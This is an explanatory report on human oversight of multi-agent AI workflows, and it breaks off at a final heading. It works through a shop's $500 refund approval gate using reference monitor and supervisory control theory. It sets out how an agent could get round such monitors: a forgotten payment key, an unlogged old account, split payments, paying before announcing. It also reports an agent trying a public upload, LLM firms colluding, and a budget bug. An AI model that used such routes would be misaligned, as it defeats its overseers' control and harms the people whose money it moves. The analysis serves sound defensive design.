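# Human oversight of multi-agent AI workflows, and the limits of rules enforced only on a shared channel

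## Agents, channels and supervisors

Human oversight of multi-agent AI workflows means that people watch, approve and correct the work of several AI agents that share a job. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and see the results. In a multi-agent workflow, or pipeline, several agents pass tasks, messages and results to one another until they finish the job. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and turn submitted documents into structured data, and a person is usually responsible for the outcome. Having that person take every step would defeat the purpose of using agents, so companies write rules about which steps need a human decision. They often enforce those rules only on the channel they set up for the agents' messages and requests.

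### From text to action

A language model on its own produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, distinguishes generative AI, which creates content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects the model to other software so that it can act without a person stepping in. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that deploy agents, says there is no consensus on the exact boundary.

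Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use a stricter test, counting a system as an agent only if it runs a loop of planning, acting and observing. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. The model first writes a plan, perhaps to find the order and then check the courier's tracking page. Next it writes a request to use a tool, in a format that software can read, containing the order number. The software runs the lookup and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The result shows that the parcel is in a depot 200 miles away, so the model revises its plan and writes the next request. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or something stops it. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" for text that one would associate with planning if a person had written it, and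 they make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and it can also include approval checkpoints, where an action waits for a person. The scaffold is the additional software around the harness that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to other services.

How much damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). Two agents running on the same model can have completely different action-spaces if one can only read an order database and the other can move money. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool. They can click, scroll and type to reach anything a person could from that machine, so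 nobody has a complete list of what they can do.

### Handing work to another agent

In the simplest form of delegation, one agent calls a second agent as it would any other tool. The first agent writes a request describing a task, and the software starts a second model with its own context window (the text available to the model). The second model runs its own loop and returns its result to the first agent as text. The two models may be identical, but they have read different text and usually have different tools.

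Standard formats for agent communication are recent. In November 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, and Google followed with the Agent-to-Agent Protocol in April 2025 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*).

Agents can hand over work in ordinary prose or in a fixed form with named fields. Reid and colleagues favour the form, because software can check that it is complete before the next agent starts. In their example, an insurance claim is passed on as a claim number, a policy number, a date and an amount, any of which a paragraph might leave out. The form also helps oversight, since a rule about large payments needs an amount that software can find. They also warn that an agent tends to treat another agent's request as already authorised, so it may carry out a request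 that the other agent had no authority to make.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any link through which one agent's behaviour depends on another's, including a file that both can read and write. Two employees' assistants that edit the same calendar are linked in this sense, even if they never message each other.

### Three arrangements

In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of work before anything runs, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Customer service systems often work this way. Reid and colleagues describe a router agent that passes a query to a specialist agent along with the whole original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a larger version in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where a script contains the plan and runs many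 agents for jobs such as changing 500 files. Because the designer knows every hand-off in advance, a person can check the work at any of them or at the end. A person who starts a scripted run in Claude Code can open a list showing which phase it has reached and how many agents have finished.

In a workflow with a coordinator and subagents, a model decides the order of work. The coordinator splits the job, starts subagents for the pieces and collects their results. IMDA calls this the supervisor pattern, but the supervisor in the rest of this discussion is a human. That person gives the coordinator a task and reads its report. Anthropic recommends subagents in Claude Code for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and logs. The subagents return a summary to the conversation that started them, so someone who follows only the main conversation doesn't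 see their work directly.

Peers on a shared message channel write to one another directly, as in Claude Code's agent teams. One agent acts as lead, each agent has a mailbox, and if the necessary tools are available, the team shares a task list from which members claim work. It is harder to decide where the user should supervise from, because no single conversation contains everything. Anthropic has the user supervise from the lead's screen, where every member's permission requests appear. From there the user can open any member's transcript, write to that agent or stop it. An agent cannot give consent on the user's behalf, and the software notifies an agent when a message comes from another agent rather than the user.

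Plan approval in these teams provides less oversight than its name suggests. When a member working in a read-only planning mode asks the lead to approve a plan, the software grants the request as soon as it arrives, and neither the lead nor the user reviews the plan. The member's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

Peer arrangements are the least settled of the three. Anthropic labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. Many have several agents, but these interact mainly by accident, through shared documents and codebases. Coding is the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents in parallel. The sample was small, and the finding covers only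 what these companies had built. The same report lists vendor products that coordinate specialised agents across departments.

### Before, during and after

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. A person can oversee agents at three moments, and what the person can still do differs at each.

When an action needs prior approval, it waits until a person approves it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, developer documentation from the internet infrastructure company, uses an expense claim as an example. The software checks that the amount is valid, posts a notice that the claim is pending, and can then wait seven days without keeping an agent running. If nobody answers, it can send a reminder after four hours and refer the claim to a manager after 24. When a person approves, the claim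 goes forward, and a table records who decided, when and why. If the seven days run out, the workflow ends in an error and nobody gets paid. ASD (2026) recommends this kind of human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and IMDA gives the example of a payment above a preset amount.

In supervision during a run, a person watches the agents work and steps in when something looks wrong. Stepping in cannot prevent what the agents have already done. People seem to move towards this style with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as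 a shift from checking each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though the data cannot show how closely users were watching between interruptions.

Review afterwards means that a person examines finished work or a record of it. At Nuro, a company that leaves research agents running overnight, engineers find completed code changes waiting for review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A reviewer can still reject those changes before they enter the product. But when a reviewer finds a payment in the bank's log, the money has already gone, and the reviewer can at most start trying to recover it.

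Software increasingly checks agents' actions before they run. Since August 14, 2026, an automatic check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. The check is a monitor, which is software that observes events and raises an alert or blocks some of them. It allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Passing a decision up to a person is called escalation. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

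Anthropic estimated that 73% of almost a million sampled tool calls by its business customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover only Anthropic's models. Claude classified each tool call without seeing the rest of the run or any later review in the customer's own systems. The 73% includes both cases where a person approved an action, such as a payment, and cases where a person was merely somewhere in the process. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where a mistake is often easier to undo than a bank transfer.

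### A refund above $500

A shop might handle refunds with three agents and one human supervisor. The intake agent reads customers' messages, looks up the order and posts a refund request. The refund agent checks the request against the returns policy and pays the refund. The bookkeeping agent enters the payment in the accounts. The agents work together on one shared channel, which the supervisor reads. Under the shop's rules, the supervisor must approve any refund above $500 on that channel before it goes out.

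A shared channel is the sanctioned place where agents exchange messages or requests and where software checks them against the rules. In this shop, the check is a gate, a monitor that must release a request before the action can go ahead. Suppose a customer returns a $740 coffee machine. The intake agent posts the order number, the amount and the reason. The refund agent agrees that the claim is valid and submits a payment request. The gate holds the request because of the amount. The supervisor looks at the order and approves the payment, and the gate releases it. The gate would have released a refund for a $60 kettle without waiting for approval.

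An off-channel action is any message or action by an agent that does not pass through the shared channel. Most are harmless, such as the intake agent looking up an order directly in the database, and the shop would not want the supervisor to read thousands of them. A risky one can happen without an attacker or any plan to deceive. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt, which would otherwise have made the report public.

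The shop's system could have three different designs:

- (a) The payment service accepts only requests that the channel's gate has released. The refund agent has no other way to pay anyone.
- (b) The refund agent also holds a payment key, a credential that the bank accepts directly. Perhaps a developer issued it for testing and nobody withdrew it. The bank logs every payment, and the supervisor can read the log later.
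- (c) The refund agent can also pay by a route whose log the supervisor never sees, such as an old account with a second payment provider.

The channel, the rule and the supervisor's screen are the same in all three. As long as the refund agent sends every large refund through the gate, the supervisor cannot tell from the channel which design the shop has. Suppose a $740 refund goes out another way, or the agent tries to send one that way. Which of these shops would stop the payment, which would find out afterwards, and which would never know?

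## What a monitor on one channel can prevent, detect or miss

A gate can stop the $740 refund only if the payment must pass through it before any money moves. Computer scientists worked out the consequences of that condition decades before companies had AI agents, when they were concerned with people and programs sharing one computer.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer simultaneously. Locks and guards could keep outsiders away, but they couldn't stop a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor as the defence. It checks every attempt a program makes to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program or its user may do.

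Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson counts any program that can skip the check as part of the security apparatus, so that program must be tamper-proof and fully testable too. In shop (b), the refund agent can skip the gate by using its payment key. By Anderson's standard, the shop's security apparatus therefore includes a language model, which is far too large to test completely.

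Commercial systems of the time failed in a similar way. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was itself a poor candidate for the monitor, because it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software and testers had already broken into it several times.

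In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the requirement that a system check every access to every object complete mediation. In an agent workflow, this means that every relevant action passes through the gate and no other route exists. They extended the requirement to start-up, recovery after a failure, shutdown and maintenance, when people are most likely to forget it. The forgotten testing key in shop (b) is one such maintenance route. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the supervisor approves a $740 refund and an agent then edits the amount to $1,740, the approval should not carry over.

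It is hard to confirm that a system has complete mediation. Anderson considered break-in exercises weak proof, since a team can fail to find a way round the check even if one exists. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the goal being negative, because showing that no unauthorised use can occur requires anticipating every threat. Even if every large refund in a month went through the gate, there could still be another route.

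Even a perfect reference monitor checks only authority. The shop's approval rule fits what Saltzer and Schroeder call a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgment. The gate can ensure that the supervisor approved the refund, but not that they looked at the order first.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Even a well-placed gate cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can use the full history of the current run, but not what will happen later or what would have happened in another run.

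Call the ordered list of everything that has happened a history. Schneider showed that any rule such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each history on its own, so it amounts to a set K of permitted histories.
2. Once a finite history s is outside K, every continuation of s is outside K too. The run might end at s, so the monitor cannot let a breach pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
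3. Every history outside K, even an endless one, has a finite beginning that is already outside K. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to halt the system.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, which informally means it states that some bad thing never happens. The shop's approval rule is an example, where the bad thing is a payment above $500 that the supervisor has not approved.

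The wording of a safety property affects what the gate can stop. If the rule applies to each payment separately, the refund agent can send $740 as two payments of $370, and the gate will release both. A rule that limits the total per order would stop the second payment. This rule is still a safety property, but the gate has to keep a record of earlier refunds to enforce it.

Some sensible rules don't meet the condition that each history can be judged alone. Suppose the shop forbids its agents to let one customer's file influence what they write to another customer. No single history shows whether a message leaked anything, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Schneider notes that monitors can still guard against such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file.

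The rule "every complaint is eventually answered" can't be enforced, for a different reason. It is a liveness property, which means it requires that something good eventually happen. No finite history violates it, because an answer could always come in the next step. A monitor that can only halt the agents therefore never detects a violation, and halting them would make an answer less likely.

In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, the seller's program may take no action except to provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the program can also comply by stopping, which leaves the customer without the service. Similarly, a gate can stop the refund agent from doing other work while an approved refund is waiting, but it cannot make the agent pay the refund.

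The shop's gate refuses a request but leaves the agent running, which is milder than shutting the system down. Schneider found that a monitor able to choose between halting a program and notifying it of the refusal can enforce exactly the same rules as one that can only halt it.

### Deadlines

Adding a deadline to the complaint rule makes it a safety property, because "Every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours" has a definite moment of breach. A halting monitor still cannot enforce it, because it can halt the agents but not the clock. Schneider made this point about rules that limit how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is instead a number of the system's own steps, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the system before the count runs out. But if the rule gives the agents 50 steps to answer a complaint, a gate that freezes them after the 50th step keeps the rule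 and leaves the customer waiting.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) calls an action controllable if the monitor can prevent it, and only observable if the monitor can see it but not prevent it, as with a tick of the clock. The monitor stops a controllable action that would break the rule, but when an only-observable action breaks the rule, the monitor can only detect the breach.

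One of their example rules forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the rule is not yet broken, so the monitor has no reason to stop the system. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and no monitor could have prevented that tick.

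Basin and colleagues also require the monitor to stop every history that breaks the rule (soundness) and leave alone every history that follows it (transparency). Without transparency, a gate that blocked every refund would count as a complete success, since it would never let an unapproved one through. They proved that a rule is enforceable under both requirements exactly when three conditions hold. First, every forbidden history must have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only-observable action. Second, a program must always be able to work out whether a history so far can still be part of a permitted one. Third, the system must not be in breach before it starts.

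### Monitors that drop and insert actions

*More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, describes monitors that can do more than halt a program: they can suppress a single action while the program keeps running, or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton is a monitor that can do both. Monitors with these powers can enforce all of Schneider's rules and some others.

Suppose the shop requires every refund to be followed by an entry in the accounts. Between the payment and the entry, the history breaks this rule, although the next step may fix it. A halting monitor cannot let the payment through and wait for the entry, so it would have to block all refunds. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the bookkeeping agent submits the entry, and then carry out both. This delays the refund, and if the entry never comes, the customer never gets the money.

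Insertion also helps with deadlines. If the 24 hours are almost over, the monitor could send the customer a standard reply itself. *In the Nick of Time* develops this approach with a method for finding, from the rule alone, which actions would meet an obligation that is almost due. A standard reply satisfies a rule that accepts any reply, though the customer may not consider it an answer.

None of this lets the monitor act outside its channel. An edit automaton on the shop's channel cannot suppress a payment that the refund agent sends directly to the bank.

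### Controllability and observability

A monitor often can't see every action, although Basin and colleagues assume that it does. In *On Obligations*, Hilty, Basin and Pretschner give the example of a requirement that someone who receives data must not pass it on. Whoever released the data may have no way to see whether the recipient does.

Control engineers developed a theory in the 1980s that covers both what a controller can stop and what it can see. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys this theory for systems that move from one event to the next, ranging from computer operating systems to complex industrial-style processes with many modes. A controlling program watches the events and disables some of them. The paper calls this program the supervisor, but this report calls it the gate because the shop's supervisor is a person.

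The definitions need a little notation:

- L is the set of histories that can happen, whether or not the rule permits them.
- K is the set of histories in L that the rule permits. If K contains a history, it also contains every beginning of that history.
- view(s) is what remains of a history s after one deletes every event that the gate cannot see.

An event is controllable if the gate can disable it and uncontrollable otherwise. *Supervisory Control* (Lima, 2002) lists faults, high-priority events and hardware limitations as sources of uncontrollable events.

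**Controllability.** For every history s in K and every uncontrollable event u, if su is in L, then su is in K.

Here su means the history s followed by the event u. Under this condition, an event that the gate cannot stop never turns a permitted history into a forbidden one. Basin and colleagues use a condition of the same form in their proof, with only-observable actions in place of u.

When a rule fails this test, one can look for a stricter rule that passes. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduces the question of whether a suitable controller exists to finding the largest controllable set of histories inside the permitted set. In shop (b), once the refund agent is running with its payment key, it can send an unapproved payment at any moment, and the gate can't stop it. The largest controllable set therefore contains only histories in which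 the agent never starts.

Lin and Wonham dealt with events that the gate cannot see.

K is **observable** if, for all histories s and t in K with view(s) = view(t) and every controllable event c, whenever sc is in K and tc is in L, tc is also in K.

In words, if two permitted histories look the same to the gate, they never require different decisions about what may happen next. The term is easy to confuse with Basin and colleagues' only-observable actions, which are single actions that the monitor can see but cannot stop. Lin and Wonham's term describes a whole rule, judged against what the gate can see.

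When K contains the empty history, a gate can allow exactly the histories in K if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

### Three verdicts on the $740 refund

In shop (a), if the refund agent tries to pay $740 without approval, the payment service rejects the request and no money moves, so the verdict is "prevented". This verdict depends on Anderson's requirements as much as on the gate's position. For example, if the refund agent could write to the gate's list of approvals, it could approve its own refund. Schneider likewise requires that the monitored program be unable to change the monitor's state.

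In shop (b), the agent uses its payment key and the bank pays, but nothing appears on the channel. The bank's log is an effect record, meaning evidence kept by the affected system rather than by the agent. The supervisor compares the log with the approvals on the channel and finds a $740 payment with no matching approval, so the verdict is "detected". If the gate, the log and the supervisor are counted as a single monitor, the payment is an only-observable action in Basin and colleagues' sense.

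Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of protection compromise recording. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. Detection is most useful when someone can still undo the harm. A general who knows that the enemy has read a plan can draw up another one. A shop may recover an overpayment from a regular customer, but probably not from a fraudster. Saltzer and Schroeder added that computer systems rarely relied on this method, because a clever attacker can often erase the signs of tampering. Shop (b) is less exposed to this problem as long as the refund agent cannot alter the bank's log, but someone still has to read the log.

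In shop (c), the money leaves through the old account and the supervisor has no record of it, so the payment counts as missed. That classification depends on the records the supervisor has. If an accountant asks the old provider for a statement next spring, the payment will then count as detected, several months late.

To predict the verdict, the supervisor needs to know how money can leave the shop. Testing the gate more thoroughly would not help, because the gate can run without a fault in all three shops.

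### Never pay a claim twice

The gate cannot stop a hidden payment, and that payment also undermines decisions about payments the gate fully controls.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that it never pays a claim twice, and the refund agent can still use the old account, as in shop (c). A customer has one valid claim for a coffee machine. Three events matter:

- h is a payment of the claim from the old account, which the gate cannot see.
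- r is a request on the channel to pay the claim.
- p is a payment of the claim through the gate.

In one history, s = r, the intake agent has posted the request and nobody has paid. In another, t = hr, the refund agent paid from the old account, perhaps because the channel was down that morning, and then the intake agent posted the same request. Both histories are permitted so far because neither contains more than one payment.

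After s, p would be the first payment, so sp is permitted and the customer is owed the money. After t, p would be the second payment, so tp is forbidden. But deleting h from t leaves r, so view(s) = view(t) = r. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same decision. If it releases the payment, the shop pays twice after t, and if it refuses, an honest customer goes without a refund after s. The rule is therefore not observable in Lin and Wonham's sense, and no gate that observes only the channel can enforce it without blocking honest claims.

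A more sophisticated gate would not help. The proof applies equally to a lookup table, a language model and a human supervisor who reads every message on the channel, because they all receive the same r. Deciding at random does not help either. If the gate releases such requests with probability q, it pays a fraction q of the duplicates and refuses a fraction 1 − q of the honest claims, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

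The shop can still choose which error it prefers. Suppose one claim in 1,000 has a hidden earlier payment and each claim is for $740. Releasing everything then costs an average of 74 cents per claim, while refusing everything turns away 999 honest customers out of 1,000. Most shops would reasonably choose to release everything, but the gate then does nothing to enforce the rule against hidden payments.

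The proof would no longer apply if the gate asked the refund agent whether it had already paid and the agent always answered truthfully, because the two histories would then look different on the channel. But the rule would depend on the agent's honesty and memory. If the agent had lost track of the morning's payment, it could answer "no" in good faith, and the gate still could not tell the two histories apart.

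Waiting helps only if the gate eventually receives evidence that distinguishes the two histories. If the old provider begins to report its payments to the gate, the gate can tell t from s once the report of h arrives, and refuse the second payment. But if the gated payment comes first and the agent then pays again from the old account, the shop learns of the duplicate only after the money has gone, even if the reporting is perfect. Better information makes the gate's own decisions correct, but it does not let the gate stop a payment that doesn't pass through it.

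### Systems that are not finite automata

Much of this theory uses automata, simple mathematical machines that move between states as events arrive. More of its results apply than one might expect, even if a language model with a browser and a bank connection is nothing like a machine with a short list of states.

Schneider's conditions concern histories, whatever kind of machine produces them, and his monitors may have infinitely many states. Strictly speaking, the rule against paying a claim twice needs infinitely many if the number of claims is unlimited, because the monitor must remember which claims the shop has paid. For 20 claims, it must distinguish 2^20 combinations, or about a million. In practice, this record is a database table that grows by one row with each refund. Schneider saw no reason to expect memory to be a serious obstacle for real security rules.

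Basin and colleagues model the monitor's decisions with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so their theorem covers any gate that a programmer could write. A program can decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is a finite automaton, although the program's running time may grow very quickly with the size of the rule. No program can decide this correctly for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack of memory. A company might therefore be unable to automate the check for a very expressive rule language, but an engineer could still settle it by hand for a particular rule.

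Controllability and observability are also defined in terms of sets of histories, and neither definition requires a finite number of states. The double-payment proof needs only two possible histories that the gate cannot distinguish but that require opposite decisions.

Real histories seldom look exactly the same. A refund agent that has already paid might phrase its next message differently or take longer to send it, and a good monitor might notice. A weaker form of the argument still holds. Let D be the largest difference that any gate could achieve between its release rate for honest claims and its release rate for duplicates, given what appears on the channel. D is 0 if the channel carries no evidence of the hidden payment and 1 if it always reveals the payment. For any gate, the share of honest claims refused plus the share of duplicates released is at least 1 − D. If D is 0.3, a gate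 that refuses only 2% of honest claims still releases at least 68% of duplicates. D has to be measured for actual agents, and an agent that tried to hide the earlier payment would push it towards 0.

The complexity of real systems is a bigger obstacle to prevention. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce that rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and some of those may be deep inside the system. The shop's definition of "pay" likewise has to cover every way of paying. Somebody can list and check them all if the agent has a fixed set of payment tools, but nobody can complete the list if the agent operates a whole computer. For any route missing from the list, the shop can rely only on the agent's instructions.

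## Promised behaviour and enforced protocol

Suppose the shop's refund agent has an instruction never to pay a customer except through the gate, and it posts a message on the shared channel saying that it will comply. This is promised behaviour, which is conduct that an agent was told to follow or said it would follow, with nothing to stop it from doing otherwise. Under an enforced protocol, software outside the model applies rules on the order and content of actions, so that a forbidden step cannot take effect. The wording of the rule can be identical in both cases, and the supervisor needs to know how far to rely on the promise when no gate enforces it.

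### What a promise means

Long before language models could write promises, two languages for messages between agents, KQML and FIPA ACL, defined what a promise meant. In both, the meaning of a message depended on the sender's mental state, so an agent that promised to do something was declaring that it intended to do it. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains that nobody can verify an intention without knowing the agent's inner workings, which is impossible in many circumstances.

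The problem arises even if every agent is honest. One program might keep its intentions in a list that an engineer can read. If another has no such list, nobody can settle whether it intended anything, and its designer could claim compliance with the standard just by describing the program in the right terms.

The alternative is to define a promise by the public obligation it creates. This obligation, called a commitment, is owed by one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. If the refund agent writes to the intake agent "I will pay this customer by Friday", it becomes the debtor, regardless of what happened inside the model. Similarly, a winning bidder at an auction owes the price even if he never meant to pay. Anyone who can read the message can confirm that the refund agent made the promise.

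Venkatraman and Singh use a fish auction as their example in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*. The auctioneer offers a bucket of fish at a price, and the bidders shout "yes" or "no". If exactly one bidder says yes, that bidder buys the fish. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if several do, the auctioneer raises it. Naming a price commits the auctioneer to selling at that price if only one bidder accepts, and saying yes commits a bidder to buying. A commitment can also end without being broken, as when the fish turn out to be spoiled and the auctioneer releases the bidder from paying.

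A commitment typically comes into force through a message. It ends when the debtor brings about the promised event, according to *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024). This is called discharging the commitment, and Singh and Chopra (2009) equate this with compliance.

If an agent promises to pay by Friday, it will have either discharged or broken the promise by the end of that day. Without a deadline, the shop could never call the promise broken, because the agent might still pay later. For the same reason, no monitor can detect a breach of "every complaint is eventually answered". The promise that matters most for oversight is never to pay more than $500 without approval. A single unapproved payment above that amount breaks it, but no event ever discharges it, so the agent could still break it after a year without a breach.

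### Checking promises against messages

Venkatraman and Singh designed a compliance test for agents that belong to different owners and meet on the open web. The owners may treat their agents' designs as trade secrets, so the test relies only on the agents' behaviour. An observer, which may be one of the agents, records the messages it sends and receives. A program then checks whether that record satisfies the protocol, which the designers wrote in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this holds until that happens".

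The observer also has to know which message came first, although the agents share no clock. Venkatraman and Singh solve this with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a list with one counter per agent, adds one to its own counter at each step, and attaches the list to every message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it raises its other counters to match any higher values in the attached list.

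In the $740 refund example, the supervisor's counter comes first and the refund agent's second. The refund agent asks for approval in a message marked [0, 1]. The supervisor's software receives it at [1, 1] and sends the approval marked [2, 1]. The refund agent receives the approval at [2, 2] and announces the payment in a message marked [2, 3]. The 2 in the first position shows that the approval arrived before the agent announced the payment. If the agent had not waited, the announcement would have been marked [0, 2].

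Venkatraman and Singh assume for simplicity that messages arrive reliably and that agents are not malicious and do not forge timestamps. A dishonest refund agent could hide an early payment without forging a timestamp, because the counters order messages and the payment itself is not a message. The agent could pay at once, wait for the approval, and then announce the payment.

A run that breaks the protocol shows that something is wrong with the system, but an agent that follows the protocol in one run may still act differently in other circumstances. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that their test can detect an incorrectly built agent but cannot prove that an agent is built correctly.

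Venkatraman and Singh treat the handover of the fish and the money in the fish auction as two more messages, so the observer can tell whether the buyer paid. The shop's money moves through a bank, but in shop (a) the channel still has a record of every payment. In shop (b), the supervisor can add the bank's log, since Venkatraman and Singh allow observers to pool their evidence. In shop (c), the channel contains the promise but nothing more about it, and it would contain the same if the agent had paid ten customers from the old account. Observers can use a channel's record to prove that an agent made a promise, but not that it kept a promise about what it would do elsewhere.

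### Prevention and sanction

If a promise is not enough, the shop can make a breach impossible or punish it. Researchers studying rules for groups of software agents drew this distinction well before language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises it in a review of that work. Regimentation puts hard limits on what an agent can do, as the gate does in shop (a). The other approach leaves the agent free to act, monitors it, and sanctions it if it breaks a rule.

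Electronic institutions turned these ideas into software in the early 2000s. The designer specifies the roles agents can take, the scenes where they meet, the messages they may send in each scene and the moves between scenes, but not how the agents work internally. Esteva and colleagues' AMELI, from 2004, ran such institutions as a live service. An institution for the fish auction could reject a bid from an agent that was not registered as a bidder, but it could not make the winner's bank pay.

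Regimentation depends on complete mediation. Sanctions need evidence of the breach, a way to identify the culprit, and a penalty that changes what the agent does next. An employee who pays refunds without approval may fear losing their job, but finding out how a language model responds to a penalty requires an experiment.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran an experiment in simulated markets. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly choose how much of several products to make, and prices depend on their output. Economists call this Cournot competition. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each specialising in different products, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not message each other directly.

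The experiment compared three regimes. One had no rules against collusion, and another added a written ban to the models' prompts. In the third, software outside the models turned public market results into cases with evidence, then applied sanctions from a published rulebook. Each regime had 90 runs across six pairings of models. With sanctions, the average collusion score on the paper's scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

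This is good evidence that a ban in a prompt can fail when breaking it is profitable, though the team was testing its own framework. The software never changed or blocked a firm's production decision, so the study did not test prevention. Blocking collusion would have been difficult anyway, because no single production decision is collusive in itself.

The sanctions also had an advantage that many companies would lack, because all the evidence came from market results that the software could read in full. In shop (c), if the refund agent pays from the old account, nobody has the evidence to open a case. Even with full evidence, severe collusion remained in about five of the 90 runs. That failure rate may be acceptable for market shares, which a regulator can correct later, but less so for payments that nobody can recover.

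### A protocol that withholds tools

The approval rule for refunds suits regimentation better, because the forbidden step is a specific tool call. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, a preprint by an independent researcher, presents a software library that enforces this kind of rule on a language model. The library treats a protocol as a state machine with five parts:

- S is a finite set of states.
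- A is a finite set of actions.
- s₀ is the state in which every session starts.
- F is the set of final states, in which the session is over.
- δ gives, for a state s and an action a, the set of states that may follow. If δ(s, a) is undefined, the action is forbidden in that state.

Sikaroudi's own example is a refund agent:

| State | What the model can request | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
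| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified or denied |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Ask a human to approve | Refunded or denied |
| Refunded or denied | Nothing | None |

On each turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools the current state allows. For example, a model that has not yet verified the customer's identity has no tool for proposing a refund. If it calls that tool anyway, Concordat returns an error and does not run the tool. Concordat also turns off parallel calls, so that any state change caused by one call takes effect before the model makes the next.

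In the first live run, the changing list of tools led a model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and had each tool result end with the actions now available.

The model can request approval but cannot make the decision, which comes from an approver function supplied by the company's own application. Concordat therefore guarantees a human decision only if that function gets the decision from a human. A developer who wanted to avoid manual approvals could write one that always returns "approve".

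Concordat checks a protocol before the agent runs, and rejects it if a session could never reach one of its states or if some state has no path to a final state. The agent therefore always has a legal way to finish, although nothing makes the model take it.

Concordat also checks agents that developers build by extending an existing one. If a developer adds an instant refund that leads straight from the start to "refunded", Concordat rejects the new agent and reports the steps it would skip. The general test is to delete from every possible run of the new agent the steps that the original did not have. The remaining steps must form a run that the original allowed, and the new agent may enter one of the original's states only when the original could have been in that state too. Any step that needed a human in the original must still need one.

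Enforcement software can also have bugs. An agent in Concordat has a budget of tokens and tool calls, and when it hands work to another agent, it gives up part of that budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Concordat is about 850 lines long, which at least comes close to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely.

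### Customers who won't say yes

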